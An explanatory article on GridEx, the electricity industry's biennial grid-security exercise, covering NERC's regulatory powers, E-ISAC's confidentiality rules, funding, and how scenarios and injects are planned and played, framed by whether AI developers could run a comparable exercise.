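# GridEx, the North American electricity industry's recurring security exercise, and whether AI developers could run one like it

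## What GridEx is and how the grid's defenders are organized

GridEx is a security exercise that the North American electricity industry holds every two years. For two days in November, utilities, police forces, government agencies and companies from neighboring industries practise responding to a simulated attack on the power grid. The attack usually combines hacking with physical damage, so a utility might face both malware in its control systems and gunfire at its substations. Nobody switches off any real equipment. In a separate one-day discussion, senior executives and government officials work through the decisions they would have to make in a disaster on that scale.

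The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which warns utilities about threats, hosts GridEx. It belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that writes and enforces the grid's reliability rules. NERC ran the first GridEx in 2011 and the eighth in November 2025.

Hundreds of companies share one grid, and trouble at one can spread to the rest within minutes, so they need to rehearse together as well as alone. The companies that train the most capable AI models may also face emergencies that no single company can handle, such as the theft of a model or an AI system that its developer cannot promptly stop. How much they could borrow from GridEx depends on how much of its design is specific to the grid.

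### How the bulk power system runs

Power plants feed electricity into transformers, which raise its voltage so that less energy is lost as heat during transmission. High-voltage lines carry it between regions. Substations then lower the voltage, and local wires take the power to homes and businesses. The large generators, the high-voltage lines and the systems that control them make up the bulk power system, while the local wires make up the distribution system.

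In January 2026, ice from Winter Storm Fern brought down trees and local lines across the South, and about a million people lost power. The bulk power system held throughout, as NERC's chief executive told a House of Representatives subcommittee in *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026). Repair crews know how to deal with fallen local lines, however long the job takes. GridEx is mainly about failures of the bulk power system, which can black out whole regions at once and leave operators to restart plants and lines carefully in sequence.

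Operators of the bulk power system have little time to react when something goes wrong. Batteries and reservoirs store only a small share of the electricity customers use, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 60 cycles per second. If it drops far enough, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage to them, which makes the shortage worse. Operators can stop the decline by deliberately cutting off some customers, which the industry calls load shedding.

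They do this work from control centers, which utilities staff around the clock. Sensors at plants and substations report voltages, power flows and the positions of switches every few seconds. Software turns those readings into a picture of the grid and warns of trouble. Operators can open or close a switch a hundred miles away, or tell a plant to raise its output by electronic signal or telephone. Voice lines are important because, when the screens go blank or the readings look wrong, an operator's best source of information is often a person standing in the substation.

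The blackout of August 2003 is the standard example of what happens when operators lose an accurate view of the grid. Alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the utility's operators did not realize that they were losing transmission lines. The disturbance spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Although no attacker was involved, the blackout showed that someone who wanted to bring down the grid could target its data as well as its equipment.

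Investors own some utilities, and cities or customer cooperatives own others. In many regions an independent system operator, which owns no lines, runs the transmission network and the wholesale market for the companies that do. Reliability coordinators rank above the individual control centers, and each monitors a wide area and can direct the utilities within it. Some independent system operators also do this job. According to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx Report* (2016), reliability coordinators are the highest authority over the grid's day-to-day operation, and there were 16 across North America. The United States has twelve reliability coordinator areas today.

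### The institutions around the grid

NERC is a not-for-profit corporation that covers the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of the Mexican state of Baja California. Its standards bind the companies that own, operate and use the bulk power system. It answers to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves those standards, in the United States and to Canadian authorities in Canada. Six regional organizations called Regional Entities, down from eight in 2014, do much of the work of checking that companies comply.

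E-ISAC has a different job from the rest of NERC. Utilities tell it about suspicious emails, intrusions and prowlers at substations, and its analysts look for patterns and send out warnings. Utilities will report these things only if they trust that NERC won't penalize them for what they tell E-ISAC. The arrangements that separate E-ISAC from the rest of NERC therefore matter a great deal to whether GridEx could work elsewhere.

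The industry's chief executives have their own channel to the federal government, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC). It grew out of a 1998 request from the Department of Energy to NERC for help coordinating critical infrastructure protection. In August 2013 NERC's board approved a new charter that brought in many more senior executives. The ESCC's government counterpart is the Energy Government Coordinating Council, a group of agencies led by the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security. The two councils exist so that the people who can commit a company's or a department's money already know each other when something goes wrong, and neither council operates any part of the grid.

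All of these bodies had work to do during Winter Storm Fern. NERC's monitoring staff held several calls a day with the Regional Entities about fuel supplies and the state of the system, and sent daily updates to FERC and the Department of Energy. The ESCC convened calls before the storm arrived, which Robb described as a first for a winter storm. Grid operators declared 26 energy emergency alerts between January 24 and February 3, including two at the highest level, but never had to shed load. The Department of Energy issued twenty emergency orders under a law that lets it direct power plants to run in a crisis.

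That is a fair picture of the industry coordinating well, but a storm is an easier test than an attack. Forecasters see a storm coming, and it does not adapt to the defenders' response. Utilities also have long practice in lending each other repair crews, whereas few have staff to spare who can analyze malware. An attack would put the same people on the same calls with no warning, against an opponent who might still be inside the network. Real attacks of that sort have been too rare to learn from, so the industry uses GridEx to practice instead.

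### Distributed play and the executive tabletop

Most of GridEx is distributed play, in which participants take part from their own workplaces. A control-room operator in Connecticut and a security supervisor in Manitoba respond to the same two-day scenario, using their own emergency plans. Each organization adapts the scenario to its own plants, lines and concerns.

Participants are either planners or players. Planners design and run their organization's exercise, so they know in advance what will happen. They keep the scenario from players until the exercise begins, and players then respond as they would to real events. In 2013 there were about 500 planners and 1,500 players, according to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014), which gives some idea of how much work the preparation takes. Organizations can also sign up as observers, who get the planning material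 but do not interact with the active players.

Planning for GridEx can become a large part of someone's career. Jesse Sythe, who now manages the GridEx program at E-ISAC, coordinated five successive exercises at the Connecticut control center of the utility Eversource, according to a profile that accompanies Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). Sythe prepared the events that players would face and built scenarios for the simulator that operators train on. Each exercise produced a list of things to fix.

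Players learn of the events through injects. An inject is a single piece of simulated information, such as an alarm, a phone call from a worried plant manager or a television report, that planners use to provoke a response. The master scenario event list sets when each inject arrives. NERC and a working group of industry volunteers write a baseline list, and each organization's planners build their own from it.

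In the 2015 exercise, a central team in McLean, Virginia, called exercise control, sent the baseline injects to each organization's lead planner, who passed them on to the right players. Early injects described control systems behaving strangely, break-ins at substations and drones overhead. Players had to decide what each inject meant and whom to tell, such as the control room, the police, the reliability coordinator or E-ISAC. If they called an organization that had not joined the exercise, exercise control played the part of that organization.

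The real grid has to keep running during the exercise, so planners keep the two separate. Reliability coordinators have their own messaging system for live operations. In 2015, they used a separate email address instead of that system for their exercise messages, and exercise control forwarded the messages to the other coordinators.

The executive tabletop is the smaller part of GridEx. Attendance is by invitation, and in 2013 and 2015 there were a little over thirty participants, plus observers. A facilitator takes chief executives and senior officials through a scenario worse than the one the players face and asks what they would do. They don't operate anything, even in simulation. They discuss decisions beyond a control room's authority, such as which customers should get power back first, what to tell the public, and which regulations the government might have to suspend.

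After the exercise, E-ISAC sends planners an after-action survey and invites organizations to share what they learned. NERC then publishes a report with recommendations, usually the following March.

### From Stuxnet to GridEx IX

The first GridEx followed the discovery in 2010 of Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site by tampering with the devices that controlled them. The attack worried operators of other industrial machinery. Kate Ledesma of E-ISAC wrote in *GridEx*, an October 2021 article in Security Magazine, that NERC designed the first scenario with Stuxnet and similar incidents in mind. The exercise was first conceived as a tabletop discussion between industry and government about cyber incidents. When it took place in November 2011, it also included a distributed part, and about 75 organizations joined.

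GridEx II, held in November 2013, added physical attacks to the scenario. That April, someone had fired rifles at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, causing more than $15 million in damage. Ledesma names Metcalf among the events that showed what a physical attack could do. But Metcalf cannot fully explain the addition, because the working group that designed GridEx II formed in February 2013, two months before the shooting, and a NERC task force had already studied a coordinated physical attack on the grid in a May 2012 report.

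The executive tabletop in its present form also dates from 2013. In 2012 the ESCC asked senior officials how industry and government would work together if an emergency put the power out for weeks or months. The two sides agreed to write a scenario severe enough to raise policy problems the industry had never faced, and NERC offered to run it as part of the exercise it was already planning. GridEx has therefore combined two exercises with different origins from early on. Security specialists wanted distributed play to test response plans, while executives wanted the severe tabletop to learn what the government would do.

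Their timing has changed, as the table shows.

| Exercise | Date | When the executive tabletop took place |
|---|---|---|
| GridEx 2011 | November 2011 | Alongside distributed play |
| GridEx II | November 13–14, 2013 | From near the end of distributed play |
| GridEx III | November 18–19, 2015 | On the second day of distributed play |
| GridEx IV | November 2017 | Alongside distributed play |
| GridEx V | November 2019 | Alongside distributed play |
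| GridEx VI | November 16–17, 2021 | After distributed play |
| GridEx VII | November 2023 | After distributed play |
| GridEx VIII | November 18–19, 2025 | On November 20, the day after distributed play |

Before 2021 the two parts overlapped, so a chief executive at the tabletop could not also lead the company's crisis team in the distributed play. Since then, chief executives have been able to do both, and to arrive at the tabletop knowing how their companies coped.

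Distributed play grew from a day and a half in 2013 to two full days in 2015, when NERC also began to urge reliability coordinators to organize the exercise across their own areas. The scenarios have changed with current events. In 2019 players called on the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program, through which utilities give each other cybersecurity help, much as they send each other repair crews after a hurricane. In the 2021 scenario, a hostile state had tampered with critical components before utilities bought them, and the planners gave more attention to the natural gas and telecommunications companies the grid depends on. The 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*.

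Participation in GridEx peaked at more than 500 organizations in 2019. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, counted more than 370 at GridEx VIII (APPA, 2025). That was 48 percent more than in 2023 but still well below the peak. To bring in smaller utilities, E-ISAC had added "GridEx-in-a-Box". MRO's *GridEx VIII*, from the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of the Regional Entities, describes it as a shorter, ready-made exercise for utilities without the staff to write their own.

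NERC published its report on GridEx VIII on March 2, 2026. As APPA noted, the report sets out the improvements NERC wants to make for GridEx IX. That exercise is due in 2027, and registration was open by October 2026.

By then the industry will have been running GridEx for sixteen years. Participants generally speak well of it. In 2015, every organization that answered the after-action survey said it had met expectations "well" or "very well". But people can enjoy an exercise and learn from it without anyone fixing the weaknesses it exposed. The questions to ask of the record are whether GridEx changes how the grid would fare in a real attack, and whether another industry could copy it without a NERC or a century's habit of mutual aid.

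## Choosing who runs the exercise: NERC's powers, money and confidentiality rules

NERC can fine utilities for weak security, but it also invites them to practise for a security disaster and report how they did. Most companies would rather not show their failures to a regulator. To address this, NERC makes the exercise voluntary and has E-ISAC run it, whose staff may not pass on evidence of violations. Organizations also take part from their own sites, so NERC sees few of their mistakes unless they choose to describe them.

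### What section 215 lets NERC do

For most of its history NERC had no power to fine anyone. The industry set it up in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, and utilities followed its standards voluntarily. Congress responded to the blackout of August 2003 with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies a single organization to write and enforce binding reliability standards. FERC chose NERC in 2006, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

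Section 215 requires that organization to be independent of the companies it regulates, while giving them a fair say in choosing its directors. NERC's board of trustees is elected by its Member Representatives Committee, whose seats are divided among investor-owned utilities, cooperatives, power marketers, large and small customers, state governments and other groups. Trustees may not work for companies that NERC regulates. NERC's minutes for an April 2026 meeting list eleven trustees plus Robb, who sits on the board as chief executive (NERC, 2026).

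Industry experts draft the standards, the industry and other interested parties vote on them, and the trustees send the results to FERC. FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself.

A recent case shows how much influence that still gives FERC. In July 2024 NERC asked it to approve eleven revised cybersecurity standards that would let utilities replace physical computers with virtual ones. NERC also wanted to let companies depart from some requirements when their systems could not meet them. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), FERC objected that companies would grant themselves exceptions without having to report them. It approved the standards in March 2026 but told NERC to write criteria for the exceptions, make companies report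 them and file anonymized figures every year. FERC's order (2026) gave the reasons as oversight, consistency and "alternative mitigation", meaning another protection in place of the missing one.

Those standards take effect on April 1, 2028, almost four years after NERC submitted them. FERC does not approve GridEx scenarios, so planners can test utilities against a new kind of attack much sooner than NERC can require them to defend against it.

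Enforcement usually starts with a Regional Entity, which finds a violation or learns of it from the company and negotiates a settlement. NERC reviews the settlement and files it with FERC, and any penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC steps in. The maximum US penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Most cases end without a fine, because the risk was small and the company has fixed the problem. But in 2019 NERC filed a $10 million settlement covering one company's 127 violations of NERC security standards, so a utility's lawyers have reason to be careful about what NERC learns.

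### Keeping E-ISAC apart from enforcement

E-ISAC dates from 1999. The April 2026 minutes list its chief executive, Michael Ball, among NERC staff. Only internal rules keep E-ISAC's work separate from enforcement.

The main barrier between E-ISAC and NERC's compliance staff is a code of conduct that binds both groups. As NERC described it to Utility Dive, E-ISAC staff may not share information about potential violations with compliance staff, who may not seek it from E-ISAC. The two groups also use separate computer networks. Tom Alrich, a security consultant, told Utility Dive that NERC had "built a literal wall" through its Washington office to divide them.

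E-ISAC (2026) promises in its guide for members not to disclose confidential information, or information that could be traced to a company, "without the organization's explicit consent". Before sharing a member's report more widely, it removes anything that identifies the member, unless the member has agreed otherwise.

In June 2023 a group continuing the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to rethink cyber defense, found that in-house lawyers sometimes advised electricity companies to withhold information from E-ISAC. The lawyers were worried about liability, including enforcement action. NERC replied that its safeguards had worked "effectively and without fail". Alrich also thought the concern was overblown, but noted that it had persisted despite a physical wall.

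The lawyers' advice may be sensible even if NERC is right. When a utility reports a suspicious email, other utilities get most of the benefit, but only the reporting utility would be harmed if the separation failed. NERC can lower that risk, but it can't prove to an outsider that information will never leak between two parts of one organization.

FERC has had its own doubts about E-ISAC sharing some of what it learns with the people at NERC and the Regional Entities who develop standards. RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing* reports that NERC tried to reassure FERC that this does not breach the confidentiality of the companies concerned. The sharing probably leads to better standards, because the people developing them know about real attacks. But a utility that reports a weakness could contribute to a rule that it then has to pay to follow, even if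 it is never fined.

GridEx poses less of a problem than everyday information sharing, because the attack is fictional. An operator who overlooks a simulated alarm breaks no standard. It is more awkward when the exercise exposes a real violation. A team might turn to its backup procedures, for example, and find that nobody has updated them for years. The code of conduct bars E-ISAC from passing that on, but it doesn't excuse the violation. An auditor may still find it later, and the utility has to decide whether to report itself.

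### What utilities have to do, and what they can skip

Taking part in GridEx is voluntary, but a utility may be required to follow CIP-008, the reliability standard on planning for cyber incidents. (CIP stands for critical infrastructure protection.) The current version, CIP-008-6, will still be in force during GridEx IX in November 2027, because its successor, CIP-008-7, is among the eleven standards that take effect in April 2028.

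In *CIP-008-6 R2 Incident Response*, Georgoulis (2025) explained the testing rule to utilities on behalf of Texas RE, the Regional Entity for Texas. A utility must test each response plan at least once every 15 calendar months. It can do this by responding to a real reportable incident or by holding a paper drill, a tabletop discussion or an operational exercise.

Distributed play can satisfy that rule, and Georgoulis listed GridEx as a resource for meeting it. But taking part is not enough by itself, because the test has to involve a "reportable" incident, one that compromises or disrupts either a control system that the grid depends on or the electronic defenses around such systems. A utility that practises only for gunfire at a substation has not tested its cyber plan. To get credit, a planner has to include a cyberattack that meets the definition and make sure that players use the company's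 actual plan.

GridEx also runs too rarely to meet every testing deadline. A utility that used GridEx VIII as its test in November 2025 has to test again by February 2027, nine months before GridEx IX. If it holds that test in August 2026 or later, it can use GridEx IX as the next one. GridEx can therefore replace about every other test, and utilities need to run a smaller drill of their own in between.

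CIP-008 exempts companies that have only low-impact control systems, and NERC's *CIP-008-7* keeps that exemption. NERC's standards rate control systems as high, medium or low impact according to how much harm their loss could do to the bulk power system. The exempt companies have to test their plans under another standard, CIP-003, but only once every 36 months, so GridEx alone could be enough for them. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a version of CIP-003 with stronger protections for low-impact systems.

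| Activity | Mandatory? | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the cyber incident plan for high- and medium-impact systems | Yes, under CIP-008 | At least every 15 months |
| Testing the plan for low-impact systems | Yes, under CIP-003 | At least every 36 months |
| Telling E-ISAC about a reportable cyber incident | Yes, under CIP-008 | Within an hour of identifying it |
| Sharing other threat information with E-ISAC | No | At any time |
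| Taking part in GridEx | No | Every two years |

As the table shows, E-ISAC relies partly on goodwill, but utilities have to notify it of serious incidents. Their staff therefore need to know how to reach it quickly, and GridEx gives them a chance to practise.

Using GridEx for compliance also opens part of the exercise to enforcement scrutiny again. Utilities must keep records of each test, including any departures from their plans, and then have 90 days to record any lessons and update the plans. Auditors can ask for all of this, and incident response was one of NERC and the Regional Entities' priorities in 2025. Departing from a plan is not a violation as long as the company records it, but a cautious compliance department might still prefer a tidy exercise that produces few lessons. A utility could avoid the conflict by testing its plan with a modest drill and using GridEx to try things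 that might go badly, but it would then have to pay for two exercises.

### Who pays for it

NERC charges the companies that supply electricity to customers, mostly in proportion to how much electricity their areas use, and those companies pass the cost on in their bills. NERC's trustees approve a budget each August and send it to FERC. FERC accepted the 2026 budgets of NERC and all six Regional Entities on October 30, 2025, according to WECC, the Regional Entity for the western states.

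These charges, which NERC calls assessments, are set to nearly double from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million in 2029 under NERC's latest plan, according to *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026) by APPA, LPPC and TAPS, three associations of public power utilities. The plan raises them by 10.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029, which implies about $114 million in 2026. Spread over all the electricity that Americans and Canadians use, even the 2029 figure is roughly 30 cents a year for a typical household.

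Only part of that money goes to E-ISAC, which spends only part of its share on GridEx. *NERC’s role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information*, a critical article on Energy Central, puts E-ISAC's cost to electricity customers at $38 million, which covers its analysts and warnings as well as the exercise.

E-ISAC charges no fee for GridEx, but participants pay for their own staff's time. If all 1,500 players in 2013 had stayed to the end, they would have spent more than 2,000 working days on the exercise, on top of the planners' months of preparation. Most of the cost of GridEx is therefore not in NERC's budget. A large utility may easily absorb this cost, but at a small one the person who would plan the exercise may also have to keep the network running.

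Utilities help pay for E-ISAC's share of the work on GridEx through compulsory assessments, whether or not they take part, so staying away saves them only their own staff's time. If companies paid only when they joined, some would stay away and hope to benefit from their neighbors' preparation, as often happens in joint industry projects.

NERC's rules generally use penalty money to reduce the assessments companies owe the following year. If NERC could instead expand by collecting penalties, utilities would have good reason to distrust an invitation to show their weaknesses. FERC approved a waiver of the rules on penalty funds along with the 2026 budgets, as RTO Insider's *FERC Accepts 2026 ERO Budgets, Approves Waiver* noted, but assessments remain NERC's main income.

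### The Traffic Light Protocol and what the public doesn't see

E-ISAC uses the Traffic Light Protocol to control who sees its information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains this set of labels, which security teams around the world use. The sender chooses the label. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a particular meeting. Recipients can share AMBER information with colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to colleagues. Recipients can share GREEN information within their wider community but may not publish it. CLEAR information can go to anyone.

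Suppose someone phones a control room pretending to be from its software supplier. The utility might send E-ISAC a full account marked AMBER. With the utility's consent, E-ISAC could then remove the names and send the rest to other utilities marked GREEN, so their operators know what to listen for. The labels are a convention, and there is no legal penalty for ignoring them. They work because anyone who ignores them will probably stop receiving useful information.

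The same habits shape the public reports on GridEx. They give totals, percentages of survey answers and general recommendations, but don't reveal which utility missed an alert or which control center lost track of events. Those details would show attackers where defenders are slow. They would also embarrass people who had volunteered to be tested, which is a weaker reason for secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular omission.

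NERC and FERC have also become more secretive about real violations. The public version of the $10 million settlement left out the company's name. In 2020 the staffs of FERC and NERC decided to stop publishing the details of cybersecurity penalties, saying they could help attackers. The public can't compare a utility's performance in GridEx with its record of following the rules because neither is public.

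### Would someone else do it better?

The most obvious alternative is the federal government. The Department of Homeland Security has run a national cyber exercise, Cyber Storm, since 2006, and now does so through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A government agency can draw on classified intelligence when it writes a scenario, and it has no members to please. Ron Fabela of the security company Xona Systems suggested to Utility Dive that CISA could take over E-ISAC entirely, which would ease the fear that sharing information might lead to a compliance case. But he also warned that federal agencies lag behind the private sector in carrying out policy. The Solarium group concluded that E-ISAC would probably lose funding and relationships its work depends on if it were removed from NERC.

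Events in 2025 supported the Solarium group's worry about money. The critic on Energy Central had wanted utilities to rely on a different center, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which served state and local governments largely at federal expense. Its federal funding ended in September 2025, and it began charging for membership. The day after the funding ended, a government shutdown began that lasted until less than a week before GridEx VIII. Participants said the shutdown had not affected the exercise, according to a summary on RTO Insider's *E-ISAC* page, but the test would have been harder if it had continued until federal officials were due to take part. An agency that had to send its planners home for six weeks that autumn would have struggled to hold an exercise in November.

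A federal exercise would have two further drawbacks. US agencies have no authority over Canadian utilities, whereas NERC already works in both countries. Federal agencies must answer public requests for documents. Congress has exempted sensitive information about the grid from disclosure, but a company would have to trust an agency, and perhaps a court, to apply the exemption.

At the other extreme, an industry can run an exercise without any regulator. The securities industry's trade association has done so since 2011 with Quantum Dawn, a series in which banks and exchanges rehearse for cyberattacks. Participants needn't fear a fine from the host, but a trade association can't make anyone test a response plan, and it depends on money that members can withdraw. Because of NERC's mandatory standards, utilities already have plans, people assigned to carry them out and a deadline for the next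 test. Much of the seemingly voluntary enthusiasm for GridEx depends on these standards, which matters for any industry, including AI, that hopes to copy the exercise without the regulation.

NERC's arrangement seems better than either alternative for getting utilities to take part, but it is less good at producing an honest public account of how they did. Utilities vote for the trustees, answer the survey and provide volunteers who help write the scenario. E-ISAC designs the exercise, receives players' reports during it and publishes the results, so it is partly assessing its own work. A report that made well-known companies look helpless would also make it harder to recruit for the next exercise.

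The Energy Central critic went further and accused unnamed people of profiting from a "cozy relationship" with NERC and E-ISAC, but offered no evidence. NERC does fine the companies that help elect its board, and its GridEx reports do criticize the industry in general terms. The more likely bias is toward vague reporting, so readers may learn that communication needs to improve without learning how many utilities failed to reach their reliability coordinator, or whether that number had fallen since the last exercise.

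The public power associations, whose members help fund NERC, asked it in their budget comments to tie major spending to measurable results and not "simply expanded activity". They were writing about NERC's spending as a whole, and they were not neutral, since they also wanted the assessments that fund it to rise more slowly. But attendance, the figure people quote most often about GridEx, measures that kind of activity. NERC could publish better figures without naming any company by letting outside evaluators watch a sample of utilities under the same confidentiality rules. It could then report how long those utilities took to recognize the attack and how many called the right people.

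## Writing the scenario and running the two days of operational play

Planners at each utility adapt E-ISAC's core scenario, so a cooperative with forty employees and a company with millions of customers can both use the exercise. An outside evaluator at GridEx would therefore be timing each utility on a test that one of its own employees had partly written. Because no two utilities face the same test, nobody can say which did better.

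### From the first planning meeting to the inject freeze

E-ISAC organizes its preparations around an initial, a midterm and a final planning meeting, the same sequence the Federal Emergency Management Agency teaches for all kinds of emergency exercises. At the initial meeting, planners agree on what they want to test and roughly what will happen. By the midterm meeting, they have a draft scenario to discuss and can start turning it into timed events. At the final meeting, they check that the pieces fit together, but it is too late for large changes. E-ISAC also holds training webinars for participants.

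Planners begin the scenario by writing a narrative of who the attackers are, what they want, and what they damage and in what order. They need the whole story, including parts that players may never discover, because players ask questions. If an operator phones a power plant and asks whether the turbine shut down before or after the alarm, the planner playing the plant manager needs an answer that fits the rest of the story.

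Planners then break the narrative into injects on the master scenario event list. A typical entry gives the time, sender, recipient, message and expected response, so planners know what to watch for. For example, if a guard's report of a cut fence should lead to a call to the control room and nobody makes the call, the planner can send a stronger hint or let the exercise continue and record the mistake.

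E-ISAC bases its events on real vulnerabilities, weather and recent attacks around the world, according to Security Management's *Mass Emergency Planning Exercise Tests Resilience to Coordinated Converged Attacks* (2024). It has also had help from Idaho National Laboratory, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and the SANS Institute, a company that trains security specialists. Idaho's engineers showed how hackers could damage machinery in a 2007 test, when they wrecked a diesel generator by making its circuit breakers open and close at the wrong moments. The renewable energy laboratory, which the Department of Energy renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies in 2025, studies how grids behave as solar, wind and batteries replace older plants. Such expertise helps keep the attacks plausible, which matters because an engineer who thinks an attack is physically impossible is likely to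 argue with the planner instead of responding.

Players can also earn professional credit for taking part. On SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025* page, people in fields such as IT and physical security could sign up for a certificate to use when renewing their qualifications. Control-room operators have a separate continuing-education system.

Most of the detailed work happens in the regions. PJM is the independent system operator and reliability coordinator for all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C. *2025 NERC GridEx VIII* (Figuli, 2025), a briefing for the companies in PJM's area, set out a timetable that began almost six months before the exercise.

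| Date in 2025 | Step in PJM's plan |
|---|---|
| May 29 | Kick-off meeting with the owners of power lines and plants, and state agencies |
| June 30 | Deadline for organizations to confirm how they will take part |
| July to September | Meetings with individual organizations about their injects |
| September 4 | Snapshot of the grid for training simulators |
| September 5 | Deadline for injects |
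| September 30 | Inject freeze |
| October 16 | Scenario walk-through for owners of lines and plants |
| October 30 | Final planning meeting |
| November 3 | Telephone test |
| November 10 | Test of group calls and inject notifications |
| November 10–14 | Move 0, the run-up to the attack |
| November 18–19 | Moves 1 to 4, from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. each day |
| December 3 | One-hour meeting on lessons learned |

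Planning meetings also took place on the last Thursday of every month. PJM offered operators up to 16 hours of continuing education credit, but only if they took part in every activity and did no other work on the days of the exercise.

PJM froze its injects exactly seven weeks before play. A freeze lets a planner at one company rely on what the neighboring companies' planners have written, but it also keeps later news out of the script. The federal government shut down the day after PJM's freeze, so PJM's planners could not have written furloughed officials into their injects without reopening the list.

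Many control rooms have a simulator, which runs a copy of the control software against a model of the grid. PJM told every company using one to save a snapshot of the grid at 6 a.m. on the same morning, and to ask for any changes it wanted. Otherwise, one company's simulator might show a line in service while its neighbor's showed the same line out for maintenance, and their operators would waste time on a discrepancy unrelated to the attack.

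PJM also fixed the simulated temperature at 77°F for the whole exercise, although its June outline of the scenario had included a heatwave. Power lines can safely carry less electricity in hot weather, so unless the planners had dropped the heatwave, the simulated lines could carry more power than real ones could have in the weather the scenario described.

### One scenario, many versions

PJM asked every organization to write one to three injects of its own, then discussed them with each organization separately. Figuli (2025) told members in *GridEx VIII Update* that the aim was to give each of them a drill with a "meaningful impact" on its own operations. Organizations also chose whether to respond on a simulator or talk through the events around a table.

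The events of GridEx VII in 2023 show why planners need this freedom. The first column below comes from that exercise, and the other two are invented examples of how planners might adapt it.

| Event in GridEx VII | At a large utility | At a small cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Gunmen fire on transformers | Several high-voltage substations fail, and operators have to reroute power across two states | The only substation supplying the town fails, and the cooperative has to ask its power supplier for help |
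| Attackers block remote access to company systems | Hundreds of engineers working from home lose their connection | The contractor who looks after the network cannot log in |
| A bomb damages a telecommunications site | The main control center loses its link to the backup center | Repair crews' phones stop working |

Manny Cancel, who headed E-ISAC at the time, told Security Management that only about 100 of North America's 3,300 utilities are large and investor-owned. A fixed scenario written for those 100 would describe equipment that most of the others don't have, while the large utilities would learn little from one written for small utilities. Customizing the scenario also lets a planner test a known weakness, such as a backup radio system that nobody has used since the technician who installed it retired.

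But a planner can use the same freedom to avoid testing a weakness. The planner will be working with the players again the following week, and may have to explain a bad result to the executive who approved the staff time. Since nobody outside the company grades the difficulty of its injects, a smooth two days could mean its staff are well prepared or the test was easy. At a small utility, the person who best understands the emergency plan may also be the obvious choice to write the exercise, and then can't practice the response with the other players.

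Customized stories can also contradict each other. Suppose a substation connects two utilities, and one utility's planner destroys it in the scenario while the other's leaves it running. Their operators will then give the reliability coordinator incompatible accounts, and the coordinator must work out whether this is part of the attack. Utilities that plan alone have no check for such conflicts, but a reliability coordinator can catch them beforehand if it reviews every inject in its area. PJM's individual meetings and freeze allowed it to do this.

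E-ISAC could make results easier to compare by asking every organization to keep a handful of injects unchanged. The same inject would still be harder for some organizations than others. Losing a transformer to gunfire, for example, is much more serious for a company with no spares than for one with three. Common injects would work better for testing tasks that every organization has to do, such as noticing a false reading or reaching its reliability coordinator. E-ISAC would have to write new ones for each exercise, since players would remember the old ones. That seems a modest amount of work for an exercise that already has a baseline event list, and planners could still customize everything else.

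### GridEx VII, move by move

"We actually do try to break the grid," Cancel said of the scenario. In a milder attack, each department might be able to solve its own problem with its own plan. E-ISAC wants players to face the questions that come up when those plans conflict, such as whom to restore first and how to work with the government when the phones are unreliable. The scenario combines cyber and physical attacks for the same reason. Cancel acknowledged that North American companies rarely see the two deliberately combined, but said they have been used together in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

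E-ISAC divides distributed play into moves, each covering one stage of the attack. Move 0 takes place in the run-up, and Moves 1 to 4 fill the two days. Security Management described GridEx VII without numbering the moves, so the divisions below are approximate. The utility in this account, Corran Valley Power, is invented. It has 600,000 customers, a gas-fired power plant, eight high-voltage substations and one warehouse for spare parts.

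**Move 0.** Before anything fails, Corran Valley's planner plants two clues. The cyber team reads a warning about malware in a program the company uses, and a guard notices the same car outside a substation on two nights.

The cyber team has to decide whether to install a fix immediately, even though the supplier hasn't finished testing it and a faulty fix could crash the control software. The physical security team has to decide whether to call the police about a parked car, and the legal team has to decide whether the company can share the license plate number with other utilities. Neither clue is alarming by itself. The planner is mostly watching whether anyone tells the control room about both.

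**In Move 1**, cyberattacks disrupt communications and cut the output of power plants. Attackers then shoot at critical parts of transformers in several substations, and a wide area loses power. Junk traffic floods the system that employees use to connect from home, so their connections fail or come and go. False stories spread on social media.

In Corran Valley's control room, the gas plant drops off the system and a third of the readings stop changing. The operators have to make up for the lost power quickly, by calling on other plants or shedding load, without knowing which readings are correct. One transformer is also leaking cooling oil. Switching it off would cut power to 40,000 more homes, but if it stays on it may overheat and be ruined, and a replacement could take years to arrive.

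The operators want someone to inspect the substation. The physical security team refuses to send a crew until police have searched the site for gunmen, and the police are busy at two other substations. The senior operator and the security manager are both following their own plans correctly, so someone above them has to decide how long to wait.

Meanwhile the cyber team is considering whether to disconnect the control systems from the office network. That might stop the malware from spreading, but other departments would lose the data they use to direct repairs. Half the team was working from home and can no longer log in. A real participant in GridEx VII had a similar problem. It had chosen a secure system for its executives to share sensitive information, then found that some of the people who needed the system did not have access.

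The company must notify E-ISAC within one hour of identifying a reportable cyber incident, so the legal team needs to know when staff stopped merely suspecting an incident and identified one. The Department of Energy also requires a report within an hour when a physical attack causes a major interruption. The communications team wants to deny a rumor that Corran Valley has blacked out poor neighborhoods on purpose. It can say that the company did not choose who lost power only if the operators have not started shedding load, and nobody has told the team whether they have.

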